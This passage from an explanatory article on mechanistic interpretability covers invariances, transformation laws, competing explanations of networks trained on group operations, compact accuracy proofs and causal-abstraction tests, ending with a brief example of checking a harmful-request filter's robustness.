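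Without a tolerance, the 49 pairs could fall into 49 classes even if every answer were correct, because the scores for pairs such as (2, 3) and (4, 1) will rarely match exactly. A very large tolerance would merge all the pairs into one class. For this task, we can base a sensible value in between on the gap between the top two scores. If the right answer always beats the runner-up by at least 2 points, two pairs must get the same answer when their scores for each possible answer differ by less than 1. There is no such natural threshold for paraphrases.

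### A law for the variation that remains

A list of classes describes which differences a representation discards, but not how it organises the differences it keeps. For the modulo 7 network, we would have seven unordered labels. We would not know that 5 comes between 4 and 6, or how the representation moves when an input changes.

Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, gives the condition for such a law to exist. If two inputs have the same representation, they must still share one after we transform both:

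Φ(x) = Φ(x′) implies Φ(τx) = Φ(τx′),

where τ is the transformation. Let Φ be the sum modulo 7. Adding 1 to the first number turns (2, 3) and (4, 1) into (3, 3) and (5, 1), which both give 6, as the condition requires. Doubling the first number breaks it, because the same pairs become (4, 3) and (1, 1), which give 0 and 2. Knowing only that the original answer was 5, we could not work out the effect of doubling.

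A representation can therefore be perfect for a task and still have no law for some transformation. In Sun's example, the input has two parts, u and v, and the task needs only u, so the representation keeps u and drops v. If someone swaps the two parts, the new value of u is the old v, which the representation does not contain.

The opposite problem is a law that is true but empty. A representation that is the same for every input satisfies the condition for every transformation, but its law says only that nothing changes. To rule out this case, an account must also list the transformations that leave the representation of every input unchanged, which Sun calls the action kernel. For example, there are 49 ways to add a fixed number to each of two inputs modulo 7. The sum of the inputs, a constant representation, and a representation that keeps both numbers all obey a law for all 49 changes,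 but they have different kernels. The sum's kernel contains seven of the changes, the constant representation's contains all 49, and the third contains only the change that adds zero to both inputs.

Some transformations have no effect on particular inputs only. Rotating the hue of a grey object leaves it grey, for example.

Sun also tested the condition on four pretrained vision networks, using outputs computed from their features. Two inputs counted as equal if their outputs were closer than those of 99% of pairs. After the same change of hue, 25% to 46% of the equal pairs were still equal. After heat diffusion, which blurs an image, 58% to 82% were still equal. About 1% would be equal by chance. The networks therefore follow a law much more closely than chance would predict, but with many exceptions.

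Researchers often look for a law by fitting a matrix, as equivariant SAEs do. A poor fit may mean that the representation has lost information the transformation needs, or that the true law is not linear. For example, if a representation keeps u and the transformation maps u to u² − 1, no information is missing, but every linear fit will fail.

### Three explanations of similar networks

Even a complete table of classes, with a law, does not explain why the network groups inputs as it does. Without knowing the mechanism, we have little reason to expect the pattern to continue beyond the inputs we have checked.

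Networks trained on group operations are a good place to look for mechanisms, because mathematicians already know the right classes. Such a network receives two members of a group and must output their combination. One example is addition modulo 7, and a harder one is S₅, the group of 120 ways to reorder five items, where combining two reorderings means applying one after the other. The 14,400 possible input pairs in S₅ fall into classes of 120, one class for each answer. Changing only one input always changes the answer here too. Three teams studied small networks with one hidden layer that had learned this task, and they reached three different explanations.

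#### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network turns each input into a matrix and multiplies the two matrices. In addition modulo 7, the matrix for a number a would be a rotation by a sevenths of a full turn. Multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles, so the inputs a and b give a rotation by a + b sevenths. The network then scores each possible answer c by how well its rotation matches:

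score(c) = 2 cos(2π(a + b − c)/7).

The correct answer scores 2, its two neighbours on the clock score 1.25, and the answers furthest away score −1.80. The scores depend only on a + b − c, so each answer gets the same score for (2, 3) as for (4, 1). The formula also implies the law, since adding 1 to either input shifts all the scores by one place.

The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied for S₅ used 1 × 1 and 4 × 4 matrices. The score patterns predicted from these matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs. Replacing the outputs with the predicted patterns lowered the test loss by 70%, which suggests that the remaining variance was mostly noise.

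#### Matching positions

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network but found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, except in the 1 × 1 case, which tracks whether a reordering is odd or even. They found that most neurons respond to cosets, such as the set of all reorderings that move the item in place 5 to place 2.

Such a neuron can check, for example, whether two reorderings together move an item from place 5 to place 1. They do so exactly when the first moves the item to the place from which the second takes the item for place 1. The neuron compares these two places by giving the five places the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracting the number for one from the number for the other. The result is zero exactly when the places match. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing places,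 are enough to identify any reordering of five items.

The hidden layer uses ReLU, which turns negative results into zero, so one neuron outputs zero for both a match and a negative mismatch. A second neuron with the opposite signs is needed to distinguish them.

#### Shuffling a set of vectors

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. They found that the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors. In the main case for S₅, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each reordering of five items shuffles them. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors.

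This explains both earlier findings. The neurons' weights are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and they are constant on cosets because many reorderings move a given vector to the same place. The same explanation also shows why networks learn one kind of 4 × 4 matrix more often than another, a puzzle from the 2023 work. The less common kind needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

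When a network has the complete set of neurons, the score for a possible answer z to the inputs x and y depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ and y⁻¹ are the inverses of x and y. For addition modulo 7, with inputs a and b and possible answer c, this combination is c − a − b. The mechanism therefore implies both the equivalence classes and the law for every input in the domain.

### From an explanation to a proof

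An explanation that accounts for 84.8% of the variance could still be wrong about a few important inputs. To bound what their explanation left out, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof of each network's accuracy. They took this approach from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which proposes grading an explanation by how high an accuracy it can guarantee and how little computation the proof takes. The method has four steps:

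1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the idealised network's margin, which is the gap between its scores for the correct answer and the runner-up.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is too large for those differences to overturn. The real network must be right on all of them.

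In the rotation example, the margin is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75, so a real network answers correctly if all its scores are within 0.37 of the idealised ones. The scores depend only on c − a − b, so all 49 pairs have the same margin and it only needs to be calculated for (0, 0). For S₅, symmetry reduces the number of runs of the idealised network from 14,400 to one.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on S₅. Running the real network on every pair (brute force) took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the exact accuracy. The proof took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks but gave no guarantee for about half of them.

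Saving a second and a half hardly matters, but the saving grows with the size of the group. Brute-force time grows with the cube of the number of group members, and proof time grows with the square. S₆ has six times as many members as S₅, so with the same number of neurons, brute force would take about 216 times as long and the proof about 36 times as long.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that the explanation did not hold in 45% of them. Some of these lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors, for example. Among the other networks, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All of the networks had the properties that the two earlier teams described, so those properties could not distinguish the networks where the explanation held from those where it did not.

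A similar proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. This is limited evidence against the coset explanation, because the explanation leaves many of the weights unspecified. The proof had to allow for their worst-case values, and it may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Although a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, a low one may only mean that nobody has found a good proof.

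*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Both matter because brute force produces a perfect list of which pairs get the same answer without explaining why they do.

### Exchanging activations

A pattern in the activations may play no part in the computation, so an account also needs a causal test. In an interchange intervention, the analyst runs a network on one input, copies part of its activations into a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

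Suppose a network adds three numbers modulo 7, and we think it adds the first two before adding the third. For the input (2, 3, 1), the intermediate sum is 5 and the answer is 6. If we replace the activations that should hold the intermediate sum with those from (4, 1, 6), the answer should still be 6, because 4 + 1 is also 5. If we take them from (1, 1, 4) instead, the intermediate sum becomes 2 and the answer should become 3. We need both tests because replacing activations that the network never uses would also leave the answer at 6.

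Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation of a network as a claim about which activations can be replaced with activations from other inputs without affecting behaviour. The analyst makes every replacement that the explanation permits, throughout the network. If performance falls, the explanation has probably grouped inputs that the network treats differently.

An explanation that permitted no replacements would always pass, because scrubbing would leave the network unchanged. A good scrubbing result therefore means little unless the explanation permits many replacements. This is the opposite of the problem with constant representations, which satisfy every law because they are the same for every input.

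An incorrect explanation can also pass causal tests. Stander and colleagues tested their coset explanation by altering the networks. If it is right, the two numbers that a neuron combines should still cancel when both change sign, but not when only one does. Accuracy stayed at 100% when both signs changed and fell to 0% when only one did. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the information that ReLU discards, lowered the loss, as they expected. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold, the results again favored that explanation.

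### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Interchange interventions are harder when a variable is spread across many neurons. In that case, analysts train an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They replace one coordinate with its value from another input and convert the result back into activations. If interventions on the network and on an algorithm always have matching effects, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

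Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this result means very little if the map can be any invertible function. Under their assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- each layer gives every input a different state;
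- each layer has a state that leads to any given output;
- the steps of the algorithm fit into the layers of the network; and
- the network solves the task.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that every input has its own state, because the state then determines every quantity the algorithm might calculate. For the three-number network, a flexible enough map could compute the sum of the first two numbers and give it a coordinate. It could then arrange the other coordinates so that changing the sum's coordinate always leads to a state with the desired output. The map would be calculating the sum, and the network might be solving the task in some other way.

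In experiments, Sutter and colleagues dropped the assumption that the network solves the task. They used sentences in which, say, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Language models with random, untrained weights cannot predict this word. Yet with flexible maps, interventions on these models gave the algorithm's answer 100% of the time. With linear maps, the match was close to perfect only for a fully trained model. Unrestricted maps can therefore find structure that the network does not use, but linear maps can miss structure that is not linear.

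#### Implementation and explanation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) replies that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives control over the network's behaviour, but that not every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should help us predict what the network will do in new situations. If we know how a model checks whether a price is within a range, for example, we should be able to predict what it does with prices in Turkish lira. A contrived map probably wouldn't help us make such predictions.

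Sutter and colleagues also point out that their theorem only proves that a map exists. It does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs.

In practice, this reply requires a demanding test of generalisation. The untrained models got their perfect scores on held-out examples, so testing on more sentences of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Checking that the network gives the algorithm's answers without any intervention is simpler and would have exposed it.

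#### Are linear maps safe?

Restricting the maps to linear ones helps, but not enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that no competent English model should follow, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". Using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions, they found that swapping the gender coordinate changed which verb the model favoured. The map had linked a direction that distinguishes men from women to an unrelated direction that controls the verb.

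The same thing happened with a more plausible hypothesis about Llama 3.1 8B, that it represents the carried 1 when adding numbers such as 27 and 64. The search found a coordinate that seemed to represent this carry, and changing it could turn the answer from 91 to 81. But when the team removed both of the map's dimensions, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this does not rule out that the model uses these dimensions, but they are unlikely to be essential to how it adds.

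*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a perfect match between a network and an algorithm does not establish where the network represents each variable. A convincing account therefore needs several kinds of causal evidence. Exchanging a component should have the predicted effect, removing it should impair the network, and the explanation should hold for inputs unlike those used to find it.

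### Is this feasible for large models?

Nobody has produced all six components for a large language model's treatment of meaning, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon. One is that no mathematical group describes sameness of meaning. Each transformation in a group must apply to every input, but a change of wording that preserves meaning in one text can alter it in another. Swapping "big" for "large" preserves the meaning of "a big house" but not of "my big sister". Without a group, an analyst cannot check one input and infer the results for many others by symmetry.

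Proofs also become harder as networks get larger. The 2024 paper that introduced compact proofs studied one-layer transformers on the toy task of finding the largest of several numbers. Its main obstacle was small errors with no pattern that a proof could use. A proof must assume the worst case for each error, and these worst cases add up.

Current tools do not yet make up for the lack of proofs. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Predicting which edits make no difference is a large part of knowing a model's invariances, so this result is discouraging for attempts to identify them from activations.

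#### Accounts tied to one task

Partial accounts are more realistic. The explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines already has most of the components of a full account: a domain (text with a fixed line width), an invariance, a mechanism and causal tests. It lacks a bound on how often the model departs from the invariance.

Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation suits the purposes of the people who use it, which supports this narrower aim. Sun similarly limits each claim to one transformation, one place in the network and one use of the features, and reports the error.

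For example, a filter should block harmful requests however someone formats them. Its developers could take the domain to be a large sample of real requests and a list of formatting changes. They could set the tolerance by how far the filter's score can move without changing its decision. To rule out a filter that blocks everything, they would also need to check that the score rises as requests become more harmful. Interchange interventions could test whether the filter relies on the content of a request.

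The bound would have to be statistical, based on randomly chosen checks. It would not cover requests in another language or formatting changes missing from the developers' list. Metamer searches and generative inversion could help the developers find some of the missing changes, but could not prove that none remained.
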